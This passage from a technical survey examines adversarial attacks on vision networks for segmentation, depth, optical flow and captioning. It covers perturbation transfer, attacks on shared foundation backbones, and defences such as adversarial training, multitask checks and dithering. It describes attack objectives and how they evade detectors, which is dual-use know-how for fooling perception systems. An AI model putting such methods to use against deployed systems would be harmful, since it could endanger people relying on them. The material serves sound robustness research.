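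The experiment supports the proposed sequence, but its design makes the outcome unsurprising. The weak features are 1/30 the size of the strong ones, so ignoring a weak feature adds only about 1/900 as much squared error as ignoring a strong one. The perturbation budget was 10% of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 at the lowest activity level. Weak features cannot exceed 0.2, so an attacker could easily overwhelm one. Non-robust features in photographs can be much more useful than these weak features.

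Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that robust training can also increase superposition. They used sparse autoencoders to measure each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and calculated the effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one feature has 97% of the activation and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the amount of superposition.

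Bereska and colleagues adversarially trained classifiers of different sizes on digits, clothing and small photographs. With two classes, the effective number of features rose by up to a factor of two, but with ten classes it fell by up to 60%. Narrow networks tended to lose features, while wide ones tended to gain them. In ResNet-18, early layers lost up to half of their features and the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. This gain disappeared when the network was a quarter as wide.

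They suggest that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while a network short of capacity has to drop some features. This could partly reconcile their findings with those of Gorton and Lewis, whose networks had to distinguish 1,000 ImageNet classes. The two groups also measured superposition differently, and both measures depend on how well the sparse autoencoder works. Either way, networks with more features per neuron aren't always less robust.

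### How superposition complements non-robust features

The non-robust features account is about which patterns in the data a network uses, while superposition is about how the network stores them. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust if the network stores it separately and fragile if it overlaps with features that affect the decision.

Fragile patterns in the data and compression can each make a network vulnerable without the other. In the invented example with 1,000 weak cues for a distance, a network could give every cue its own dimension and an attacker could still shift them all together. In the artificial task with evidence for each class, no small perturbation fools a network that has enough dimensions, so the vulnerability of networks with too few dimensions comes from compression.

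The two explanations can also work together. Gorton and Lewis suggest that perturbations activate overlapping combinations of useful features. This would explain why networks trained on perturbed images with false labels learn something about the real task, but Gorton and Lewis did not repeat that experiment to test their explanation.

### Superposition in dense and regression networks

The test by Stevinson and colleagues relies on overlapping class directions, which most dense prediction networks are less likely to develop. ResNet-18 distinguishes 1,000 ImageNet classes using 512 feature dimensions, so some class directions must overlap. A segmentation network with 21 classes needs only 21 separate directions at each pixel, and a depth network with one output per pixel has no competing classes. If superposition makes these networks vulnerable, the harmful overlaps are probably in earlier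 layers.

Hu and Okatani's finding that attacks on depth networks act mostly through pixels the network doesn't need for estimating depth is compatible with this explanation. Changes to those pixels could activate features that have little to do with distance but overlap with features that do. However, their experiment didn't examine the network's internal features, and the pixels could affect the prediction in other ways.

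A direct test would be to narrow one layer of a depth network's backbone, add the lost parameters back elsewhere, and measure whether attacks became stronger while the clean error stayed about equal. If they did, crowded features would be a likelier cause than a shortage of parameters. The superposition account also implies that adding unrelated tasks to a backbone of fixed width could make each task easier to attack, because the same dimensions would have to hold more features.

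## Do perturbations carry over between models, images and tasks?

Perturbations designed only to cause errors often transfer between segmentation networks, but those designed to produce a particular output rarely do. An attack on a backbone damages every task that relies on that backbone. Perturbations usually transfer weakly between separately trained backbones, and there is little evidence on depth networks.

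### What transfer reveals about the cause

Some perturbations made for one classifier also mislead others, and some don't. Nakkiran's standard perturbations produced the chosen label on a new network in about half of cases, while those he designed not to transfer almost never did. A perturbation should transfer if it reverses fragile patterns that all networks trained on similar photographs use, but not if it relies on faults particular to one network.

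Neither transfer nor failure to transfer is conclusive. A perturbation may transfer because two networks share a design fault rather than because they learned the same pattern in the data, and it may fail to transfer only because the attack fitted it too closely to one network.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability*, measure transfer from network A to network B with a ratio:

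transfer ratio = (damage to B from the perturbation computed for A) / (damage to B from the perturbation computed for B)

Both perturbations have the same budget. If A's perturbation changes B's predicted distance by 3 metres and B's own perturbation changes it by 12 metres, the ratio is 0.25.

Transfer from model A to model B can be measured by dividing the change A's attack causes in B's output by the change B's own attack of the same size causes. For small perturbations, this ratio depends on the two models' Jacobians. Suppose A's output changes most when two inputs rise by the same amount, so A's attack raises both equally. If B's output depends only on the first input, the ratio is 0.71 under the Euclidean norm. If B's output depends only on the difference between the inputs, the ratio is zero, although B may be as vulnerable to its own attack as A is to A's.

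Liang and colleagues prove that transfer between two networks is linked to how well a linear layer added to one can reproduce the other's Jacobian. The result covers real-valued outputs, so it applies to depth as well as classification. It involves many orthogonal perturbations, not only the worst one, so a single failed attack doesn't prove that two networks learned different features.

One experiment tested perturbations computed for a ResNet18 classifier on five classifiers trained on another set of photographs. The ratio was 0.54 and 0.61 for the two ResNets, and between 0.32 and 0.35 for the three simpler networks. The ResNets also did best when retrained for the attacked classifier's task, which fits the theory. But they share much of their design with ResNet18, so common features may not be the only reason.

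*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that computes gradients as if the network had no ReLU functions. The resulting perturbations transfer better between classifiers, which fits the idea that networks share a nearly linear part.

### Causing any error or a chosen one

An untargeted perturbation transfers if the second network makes any mistake, while a targeted one has to produce the same chosen mistake. If a perturbation turns "dog" into "train" on one network and "horse" on another, it has transferred as an untargeted attack but not as a targeted one. A perturbation can also fail to transfer in either sense, as in an example from *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018), where VGG-16 gave the original label to an image that had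 fooled ResNet-50.

The difference between targeted and untargeted transfer matters even more for dense outputs. Suppose a perturbation makes a 19-class segmentation network mislabel every pixel, with the errors spread evenly over the 18 wrong classes. If the target is also wrong at every pixel, only about 6% of pixels will match it. The transfer would count as a failure on a targeted score, even though the segmentation is useless.

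Failed targeted transfer doesn't rule out shared patterns either. Waseda and colleagues, cited in the survey, found that similar classifiers sometimes make different mistakes on the same adversarial example. They argue that non-robust features can explain this too.

### Transfer between segmentation networks

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, found almost no transfer between segmentation networks. They trained three networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights, then computed perturbations that made one network output a label map in the shape of the cartoon cat Hello Kitty. At least 96% of the pixels in that network's output matched the target, but the cat rarely appeared in the outputs of the other two.

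Classifiers with the same architectures did share adversarial examples, so Xiao and colleagues attributed the lack of transfer between segmentation networks to segmentation itself. They suggested that different networks use a pixel's surroundings differently. The perturbations depended heavily on context. When the researchers cut two overlapping windows from a perturbed image, even the attacked network labelled the shared area differently in each.

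In *Adversarial Examples on Segmentation Models Can be Easy to Transfer*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2021) reached the opposite conclusion with untargeted attacks. They first tested whether more attack steps make a perturbation too specific to one network. For classifiers, transfer improved over the first steps but was poor again by about 100. For segmentation networks with a ResNet backbone, transfer began to decline after about 5 steps, but for one with a VGG backbone it did not decline even after 10,000 steps.

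Object size also affected whether perturbations carried over. A perturbation computed for PSPNet reduced its mean intersection over union to 2.2%, but the same network scored 64.0% when it processed the perturbed image at half size. The weights were identical in both cases, so a perturbation's failure on a different network does not necessarily mean that the two networks learned different patterns.

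Gu and colleagues therefore resized the image and its label map by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at every attack step. The table shows mean intersection over union on everyday photographs, in percent, with a budget of 0.03.

| Attacked network | Tested network | Clean | Attack at fixed size | Attack at random sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-8s, VGG-16 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 78.2 | 32.0 | 9.7 |
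| FCN-8s, VGG-16 | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 79.1 | 40.3 | 20.4 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | FCN-8s, VGG-16 | 69.1 | 44.2 | 20.0 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | PSPNet, ResNet-101 | 79.1 | 37.1 | 16.1 |
| PSPNet, ResNet-50 | DeepLabV3, ResNet-50 | 78.2 | 6.6 | 2.6 |

Random resizing raised the transfer ratio from about 0.62 to 0.90 for perturbations computed on FCN-8s and tested on DeepLabV3. Perturbations computed for PSPNet transferred much better to a different architecture with the same type of backbone than to a PSPNet with a deeper backbone. Networks with the same type of backbone often start from the same pre-trained weights, which may explain part of this difference.

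Resizing can't explain the whole disagreement, because the fixed-size attacks already did considerable damage. The choice of target and score probably matters more. Xiao and colleagues counted only pixels that matched the cat, whereas Gu and colleagues counted any loss of accuracy.

Earlier results with Dense Adversary Generation, one of the two attacks that Xiao and colleagues used, support this explanation. Xie and colleagues used it to attack two detectors with the same architecture but different training data. Perturbations made for the first detector reduced the second's mean average precision from 58.7% to 13.1%, about 83% of the drop caused by perturbations made for the second. Xie and colleagues found similar transfer between segmentation networks.

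### What this means for depth networks

Wong and colleagues computed depth perturbations that mostly failed on other networks. Like the Hello Kitty attack, these perturbations had to produce one particular output, so we can infer little from their failure about whether an untargeted attack would transfer.

Zhang and colleagues also used a target, trying to make objects appear 100 metres away. Their best transfer ratio was about 0.26, from ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, and the ratio in the other direction was below 0.1. But the choice of target can't explain every failure, because Mathew and colleagues disrupted features without a target depth map and their universal perturbations still transferred poorly.

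Random resizing might improve transfer between depth networks, but it is harder to apply to depth than to segmentation. Enlarging a photograph of a car leaves the label "car" correct, but a network that estimates distance from apparent size will output a shorter distance. To account for this, an attacker could resize the clean and perturbed photographs by the same factor and maximise the difference between the network's outputs for the two. The search would have to start from a random perturbation because the gradient is zero at the clean image.

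### One pattern for many images

*CaptionFool* (2026) calls universal perturbations "doubly universal" because they can transfer to other architectures as well as to other images. They still work against newer recognition models. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) tests them on networks that outline whatever object a user indicates with a point, a box or a phrase. One pattern reduced mean intersection over union from 78.4% to 4.0% on images, and from 70.2% to 4.6% on videos with text prompts. It also worked on other models in the SAM family.

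Dividing the damage from a universal perturbation by the damage from perturbations computed for each image gives a transfer ratio that can be compared across tasks. The table gives approximate ratios calculated from the studies' average scores. For promptable segmentation, the ratio is a lower limit because it divides by the whole clean score, which is the most any attack can remove.

| Task | Network | Ratio |
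|---|---|---|
| Promptable segmentation | SAM family | at least 0.95 |
| Stereo matching | PSMNet | 0.87 |
| Stereo matching | AANet and DeepPruner | 0.5 |
| Optical flow | RAFT | 0.12 |
| Monocular depth | networks tested by Zhang and colleagues | 0.1 |
| Reconstruction | VGGT | no more effect than noise |

One possible explanation is that universal perturbations work best when the output depends directly on learned features, and less well when a network compares images. In the earlier correlation layer example, a point with the features (2, 1) had the candidate matches (2, 1), (0, 1) and (−1, 1), which scored 5, 1 and −1. If a pattern lowers the first feature by 1 everywhere in the second image, the scores become 3, −1 and −3, so the best match stays the same. But the same pattern would lower the point's first feature from 2 to 1, so a recognition network that labels a point "car" when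 that feature exceeds 1.5 would no longer recognise the car.

The results don't fit this explanation well. Monocular depth depends entirely on learned cues but has a low ratio, while stereo matching compares two images and has a fairly high one. The stereo ratio is probably high because the separate left and right tiles can create false matches. In the example, adding 3 to the first feature of only the second candidate gives it a score of 7, which beats the true match.

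Differences between the attacks, such as their targets and search effort, may matter as much as differences between the tasks. A fair comparison would use the same budget, number of training images and search effort for every task.

### Attacks on a shared backbone

Many current systems use one pre-trained backbone for several tasks and add only a small task-specific network, called a head, for each. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attacked the backbone without using any head. They searched for a perturbation η that minimised

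cos(f(x + η) − μ, f(x) − μ)

where f(x) is the list of features for the image x and μ is the average over many images. The cosine falls as the features turn away from their original direction.

The experiment used DINOv2, which produces one set of features for each small square of the image and another for the whole image. The typical change to a colour value was about 2.6 brightness steps. The percentages in the table compare an attack on the features of the squares with attacks designed for a single task.

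| Attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation, mean intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3 | 81.4 |
| Backbone features | 0.1 | 11.6 |
| Classification only | 0.0 | 19.8 |
| Segmentation only | 40.6 | 9.2 |

The backbone attack did almost as much damage to each task as the attack designed for that task. The classification attack also ruined segmentation, but the classifier still labeled 40.6% of images correctly under the segmentation attack.

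*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* also covers depth estimation and captioning. Its attack changes the backbone's attention weights, which determine how much the model uses each part of the image when processing every other part. It can also move the final features away from their original values. The table shows the strongest result for each task with a perturbation budget of 8/255. CIDEr measures how closely a caption resembles human-written captions.

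| Task | Backbone | Measure | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | DINOv2 | mean intersection over union (%) | 42.0 | 0.8 |
| Indoor depth | DINOv2 | root mean squared error (m) | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Captioning | CLIP | CIDEr | 1.29 | 0.07 |

The backbone attack damaged segmentation slightly more than an attack designed for that task, which reduced the score to 1.0%. It affected depth less. An attack designed for depth raised the error to 2.60 metres, so the backbone attack's ratio is about 0.48.

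Even that may be too high. Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, attacked depth directly on the same size of DINOv2 and raised the error from 0.55 to 6.41 metres with a budget of only 3/255. A backbone attack can use much of its budget on changes that don't affect the depth head's output. Depth error can also keep growing, whereas a segmentation score can't fall below zero.

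Attacks on other image backbones also degraded captioning. Pulfer and colleagues attacked SigLIP, the backbone of the vision-language model PaliGemma, and reduced PaliGemma's CIDEr score from 1.31 to 0.16 without needing the language model that writes the captions.

These results don't show that one perturbation ruins all four tasks. The captioning systems used different backbones from the depth and segmentation networks. Belousov and colleagues argue that fooling a backbone compromises every task built on it, but they attacked classification, segmentation and depth separately.

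### Separately trained backbones

Transfer between heads that share a backbone is unsurprising, because they all receive the same corrupted features. The vulnerability could lie entirely in that backbone's weights, so transfer between separately trained networks is better evidence that they use common patterns.

Pulfer and colleagues tested the transfer of perturbations between 18 backbones on classification and segmentation and found it low and inconsistent. Transfer was more likely between backbones of different sizes trained by the same method, but not guaranteed even then.

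Perturbations computed for the original DINOv2 backbone reduced the accuracy of a classifier built on it to 0.2%. After the researchers retrained all of the backbone's weights for classification, accuracy under the same kind of attack was 92.4%. It was only 10.4% when they used LoRA, a method that keeps the original weights and trains small additions. The perturbations therefore depended on details of the weights that full retraining changed.

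The attention attack also transferred poorly. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, it succeeded about 99% of the time against a CLIP network matching photographs to captions, but the same perturbations succeeded only 2% to 6% of the time on three other networks.

Other studies report more transfer. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) found that one pattern, computed for a single tissue-image model, also reduced classification accuracy with six other models. A pattern that has to work on many images may depend less on one network's details. *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric* (2018) reports transfer between classification, segmentation and detection, but notes that networks for all these tasks commonly start from pre-trained classifiers. Such networks may have inherited the same weaknesses.

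The attacks themselves may partly explain the weak transfer between backbones. Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that resizing or flipping the image weakens their perturbations, and random resizing greatly improved transfer between segmentation networks. A stronger test would be to compute untargeted perturbations on a segmentation network while varying the image size, then measure the error they cause in a depth network with a separately trained backbone. If that error were much larger than the error from random noise of the same magnitude, the cause would more likely be patterns that both networks learned from photographs than flaws specific to one network.

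## Do defences built for classifiers work on dense and regression networks?

Adversarial training, the standard defence for classifiers, also makes segmentation and depth networks much harder to fool, although segmentation needs longer training or a robust backbone. Training a network on several tasks at once has helped only slightly. Researchers also report success from comparing a network's outputs and from filtering its input, but the attacks they used to test these defences may have been too weak.

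A defence can also support an explanation of a weakness, if removing the supposed cause removes the weakness. Widening FlowNetC's receptive field gave this kind of support to the explanation that a small receptive field made its optical flow estimates vulnerable to patch attacks. Most defences are less specific about the cause. Hu and Okatani's saliency masks protected a depth network only until the attacker targeted the masks too, and Nguyen and Raff's penalty on unstable outputs acts on the vulnerability itself rather than on a proposed cause.

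### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss on clean images. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss within the perturbation budget:

min over θ of E [ max L(f(x + η), y) over all η with ‖η‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network on the resulting images. In practice, a few steps of projected gradient descent approximate the maximum. Each attack step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step, so training with five attack steps takes about six times as much compute as ordinary training.

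For a linear model with one output and a max-norm budget, the worst squared error has an exact formula:

(|w·x − y| + ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|))²

Adversarial training therefore reduces the total weight, but it can also remove useful patterns from a model. In the invented example with 1,000 weak cues for a distance, the linear model with the lowest error under attack has a weight of about 0.77 on the strong cue and zero on every weak one. Compared with the best model for clean data, its squared error is higher without an attack (0.20 instead of 0.07) but much lower with one (0.26 instead of 0.83).

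When the loss is a sum over pixels, attacks and training need different losses. An attack on segmentation works best if it ignores pixels that the network already mislabels, but training has to correct those pixels. Croce and colleagues tried training with the losses from their own attacks and found no improvement over cross-entropy. One of these losses has almost no gradient at pixels that the network mislabels with high confidence, so training with it would do little to correct them.

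With real-valued outputs, a few extreme errors can dominate the loss, and for many training images the correct distances are unknown.

### Segmentation networks with robust backbones

Adversarial training with two attack steps for 50 epochs (passes through the data) is enough to make an ImageNet classifier robust. Croce and colleagues found that the same training gave a segmentation network no robustness. They then started from the backbone of a robust ImageNet classifier instead of an ordinary one, and trained the whole segmentation network adversarially with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

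The table shows mean intersection over union, in percent, for UPerNet on everyday photographs. The attacked scores are the worst result from three attacks of 300 iterations each. The cost column is calculated from the number of attack steps and epochs, with 50 epochs of ordinary training counted as 1.

| Starting backbone | Attack steps | Epochs | Cost | Clean | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
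| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 3 | 77.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Robust | 2 | 50 | 3 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 21.0 |
| Ordinary | 2 | 300 | 18 | 76.3 | 59.6 | 16.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 50 | 6 | 73.1 | 59.0 | 28.2 |
| Robust | 5 | 50 | 6 | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 |
| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 36 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 35.1 |

With ordinary training, the same kind of network scored 77.2% on clean images and 0.6% under attack at a budget of just 1/255. Adversarial training therefore made the network much more robust and only slightly less accurate.

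The robust backbone mainly saved training time. With five attack steps, 50 epochs from a robust backbone gave about the same scores as 300 epochs from an ordinary one. This comparison excludes the time needed to train the robust classifier, but such classifiers are publicly available. On ADE20K, a harder set of photographs, the robust backbone with the same amount of training raised the clean score from 26.1% to 31.7% and the score at 4/255 from 12.8% to 17.2%.

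This result suggests that classification and segmentation rely on some of the same fragile patterns, since a backbone that has learned to avoid them in classification needs less training to avoid them in segmentation. A robust backbone may also simply be an easier starting point for adversarial training. Sandoval-Segura found that combining a robust backbone with ordinary segmentation training isn't enough to make segmentation robust.

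Matyasko and colleagues published a stronger segmentation attack in 2026, so the robust networks may now score somewhat lower under attack.

### Depth without true distances

Adversarial training also works for depth networks when true distances are available. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, an attack with a budget of 4/255 raised an ordinary depth network's average error from 1.80 to 10.8. After adversarial training, its error on clean images was higher, at 2.24, but the same attack raised it only to 2.85.

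Self-supervised depth networks learn from video without measured distances. One network predicts the depth of a frame, and another predicts how the camera moved between that frame and the next. These predictions determine where each point should appear in the next frame, so a program can rebuild the first frame from the next frame's pixels. Training reduces the difference between the rebuilt frame and the original.

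Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, used this check instead of true distances. They perturbed only the frame given to the depth network and compared the rebuilt frame with the clean original. In the earlier stereo example, a car 10 metres away shifts by 36 pixels between the two images. If a perturbation makes the network predict 20 metres, the rebuilt car is 18 pixels out of place, and training adjusts the network to reduce this error.

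For training, the researchers pasted flat pictures of objects such as cars into street scenes. A printed patch can change pixels by any amount, so they limited how many of the object's pixels could change instead of how much each one could. The table shows how far, in metres, attacks moved the object's predicted depth in the network Monodepth2. The network in the last column learned from estimated depths instead of a second view.

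| Attack on the object | Ordinary training | Second view, few pixels changed | Second view, max-norm budget | Estimated depths, few pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the pixels | 6.08 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| A third of the pixels | 9.99 | 0.52 | 4.32 | 2.08 |
| Max-norm budget 0.05 | 4.74 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 1.29 |
| Max-norm budget 0.2 | 17.10 | 3.46 | 3.81 | 6.14 |

Training against changes to a few pixels also protected the network from max-norm attacks, although the attack with the largest budget still shifted the object's predicted depth by 3.46 metres. The average error on clean street scenes rose only from 2.13 to 2.16 metres. The table measures how far predictions under attack moved from the network's own clean prediction, so it shows stability, not accuracy. The attacks also changed only the pasted object, whereas Wong and colleagues perturbed the whole image.

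A method closer to those used for classifiers did worse. It trains the backbone to give clean and perturbed images similar features, without considering depth. When Cheng and colleagues used it with perturbations that changed only a few pixels, the error on clean images rose by more than a metre, and max-norm attacks did more damage than they did to the original network.

Cheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, extended the second-view method to indoor scenes and to Manydepth, a more advanced network. Belousov and colleagues argue that adversarial training, which this method uses, doesn't suit systems that reuse a large pre-trained backbone without changing its weights, because it has to change those weights and would make large-scale pre-training require far too much computation.

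### Learning several tasks

The square-root rule for attacks on several tasks, from *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, assumes independent tasks. The paper also derives a version for tasks whose gradients are correlated. If every pair of the M tasks has the same correlation ρ, vulnerability is proportional to

√((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M)

With a correlation of 0.25, a network with four tasks is 0.66 times as vulnerable as a network with one, and adding more tasks can't reduce this ratio below 0.5. The rule applies to the average loss over all tasks, so it doesn't guarantee any protection for a task that the attacker targets alone.

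The paper's experiments found a small benefit in that case. With a budget of 4/255, attacks on segmentation alone reduced the score from about 49% to about 10%, and training on a second task raised the attacked score by about 1.2 points. A second task reduced the attacked depth error by about 11%, but the error was still more than five times as high as the clean error. In indoor scenes, a second task improved robustness in 90 of 110 pairings, with an average gain of about 10% over all pairings. Combining several tasks with adversarial training added 2.4 points for segmentation and reduced the attacked depth error by 8.4%.

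These results give little support to the prediction that extra tasks make a backbone more vulnerable by crowding its features. But most of the tasks describe the same scene geometry, so they may share features rather than each needing their own.

In *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training*, Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt (2020) trained a segmentation network to estimate depth as well, then removed the depth part before testing. The network withstood noise and attacks better than one trained on segmentation alone. Since the depth part was gone, the benefit must have come from what the rest of the network had learned. It may be due to extra data rather than the depth task itself, because training on depth added about 29,000 unlabelled images to fewer than 3,000 labelled ones.

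Other researchers doubt that more tasks generally help. In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2022) found that adding tasks blindly or changing their weights gives "a false sense of robustness", although choosing tasks carefully can help. In *Attacking All Tasks at Once Using Adversarial Examples in Multi-Task Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that attacks transfer better between tasks that share more of a network. Sharing a backbone may therefore make each task slightly more robust but make it easier to fool them all at once.

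### Disagreement between tasks

A system with several outputs can also check whether they agree. At the edge of a car, the brightness of the photograph, the predicted depth and the predicted label usually all change. In *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception*, Klingner, Ravi Kumar and colleagues (2022) compared the edges in the photograph, the depth map and the label map, two at a time. Their detector flags a photograph if at least two of the three pairs match poorly. The threshold for each pair is set so that its comparison wrongly flags 5% of clean photographs.

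The table shows the percentage of perturbed photographs the detector flagged in two collections of street scenes. Strength is the typical change to a colour value, in brightness steps. In the rows marked "aware", the attacker also tried to keep the edges consistent.

| Street scenes and perturbation | Strength 1 | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 | Strength 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, projected gradient descent | 6 | 5 | 31 | 71 | 96 |
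| KITTI, aware | 5 | 8 | 28 | 77 | 96 |
| KITTI, random noise | 6 | 12 | 49 | 96 | 100 |
| Cityscapes, projected gradient descent | 10 | 37 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Cityscapes, aware | 11 | 38 | 83 | 99 | 100 |
| Cityscapes, random noise | 11 | 49 | 99 | 100 | 100 |

At a strength of 1, the detector flagged only slightly more perturbed photographs than clean ones, even though a perturbation of one brightness step is enough to ruin the output of an ordinary segmentation network. It flagged images with random noise at least as often as attacked ones, so it reacts to poor image quality in general. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a camera recording 20 frames per second would trigger about one false alarm per second.

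Knowing about the detector barely helped the attacker. Klingner and colleagues suggest that damaging the outputs conflicts with keeping the edges consistent. But an attack that makes a whole street appear 10% farther away damages the depth output and leaves every depth edge in place. The detector divides out the overall scale before it compares edges, so such an attack could escape detection if it left the segmentation unchanged.

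### Dithering the input

In May 2026, Belousov and colleagues tested dithering, a defence that changes the image before the network receives it. Dithering rounds each colour value to one of a few levels and passes the rounding error to neighbouring pixels. With levels of 0, 0.5 and 1, for example, a value of 0.6 becomes 0.5, and the neighbours share the remaining 0.1. This keeps the picture's brightness roughly the same but changes its fine pattern. The researchers usually also blurred the result.

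The tests used a small DINOv2 backbone and a perturbation budget of 3/255. The table shows the results for images reduced to three levels per colour and blurred. The strongest attack averages gradients over many altered copies of the image so that the perturbation survives this processing. In the table, "retrieval" means finding photographs of the same building.

| Task and measure | Undefended, clean | Undefended, attacked | Defended, clean | Defended, attacked | Defended, adapted attack |
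|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy (%) | 94.9 | 0.4 | 90.8 | 79.6 | 77.3 |
| Segmentation, mean intersection over union (%) | 79.3 | 21.3 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 63.2 |
| Depth, root mean squared error (m) | 0.55 | 4.11 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Retrieval, mean average precision (%) | 84.5 | 0.6 | 77.1 | 71.7 | 70.8 |

The defence protected all four tasks but moderately reduced performance on clean images. All four tasks use the same backbone, so they are not independent tests of a common cause.

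The adapted attack accounts for the rounding. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker calculates gradients as if it left the values unchanged. There are three reasons to think that this attack was too weak:

- It was slightly less effective on depth than the original attack, although an attacker who knows about the defence could always use the original attack instead.
- When the attacker rounded the image at every step, the attack mostly failed even on the undefended network, which still classified 91.6% of images correctly.
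- The study describes no adaptation to the blur, although an attacker could treat blur as the network's first layer and calculate its gradient exactly. Blur alone kept accuracy at 67.4% under the "adapted" attack.

The adapted attack made more difference without blur, lowering classification accuracy from 75.2% to 69.3% with three levels per colour and from 55.4% to 45.9% with four. A better test would calculate gradients through both steps and increase the budget until the defence fails. If accuracy stayed high at very large budgets, the attack would probably be faulty.

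Belousov and colleagues also attacked undefended backbones with 21, 86 and 300 million parameters. The retrieval score fell below 1.6% for all three, so extra capacity without robust training gave almost no protection.

### Evidence for a common cause

Among defences built for classifiers, adversarial training has the clearest benefits for dense and regression networks. This doesn't show that these networks and classifiers are vulnerable for the same reason, because adversarial training penalises sensitivity to small changes whether it comes from fragile patterns in the data, leftover random weights or crowded features.

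The loss of clean accuracy is also hard to interpret, because part of it came from stopping training too early. In the segmentation tests with five attack steps, training an ordinary backbone for 300 epochs instead of 50 raised the clean score from 73.1% to 75.5%.

The benefit of robust backbones is better evidence of a shared cause, but classification and segmentation both predict labels. To test whether the cause extends to regression, researchers could repeat the experiment with two depth networks, one starting from a robust classifier's backbone and the other from an ordinary one, and give both the same adversarial training. If the first became robust much faster, classification and depth estimation would probably share fragile patterns. Otherwise, depth networks would be more likely to have weaknesses of their own.
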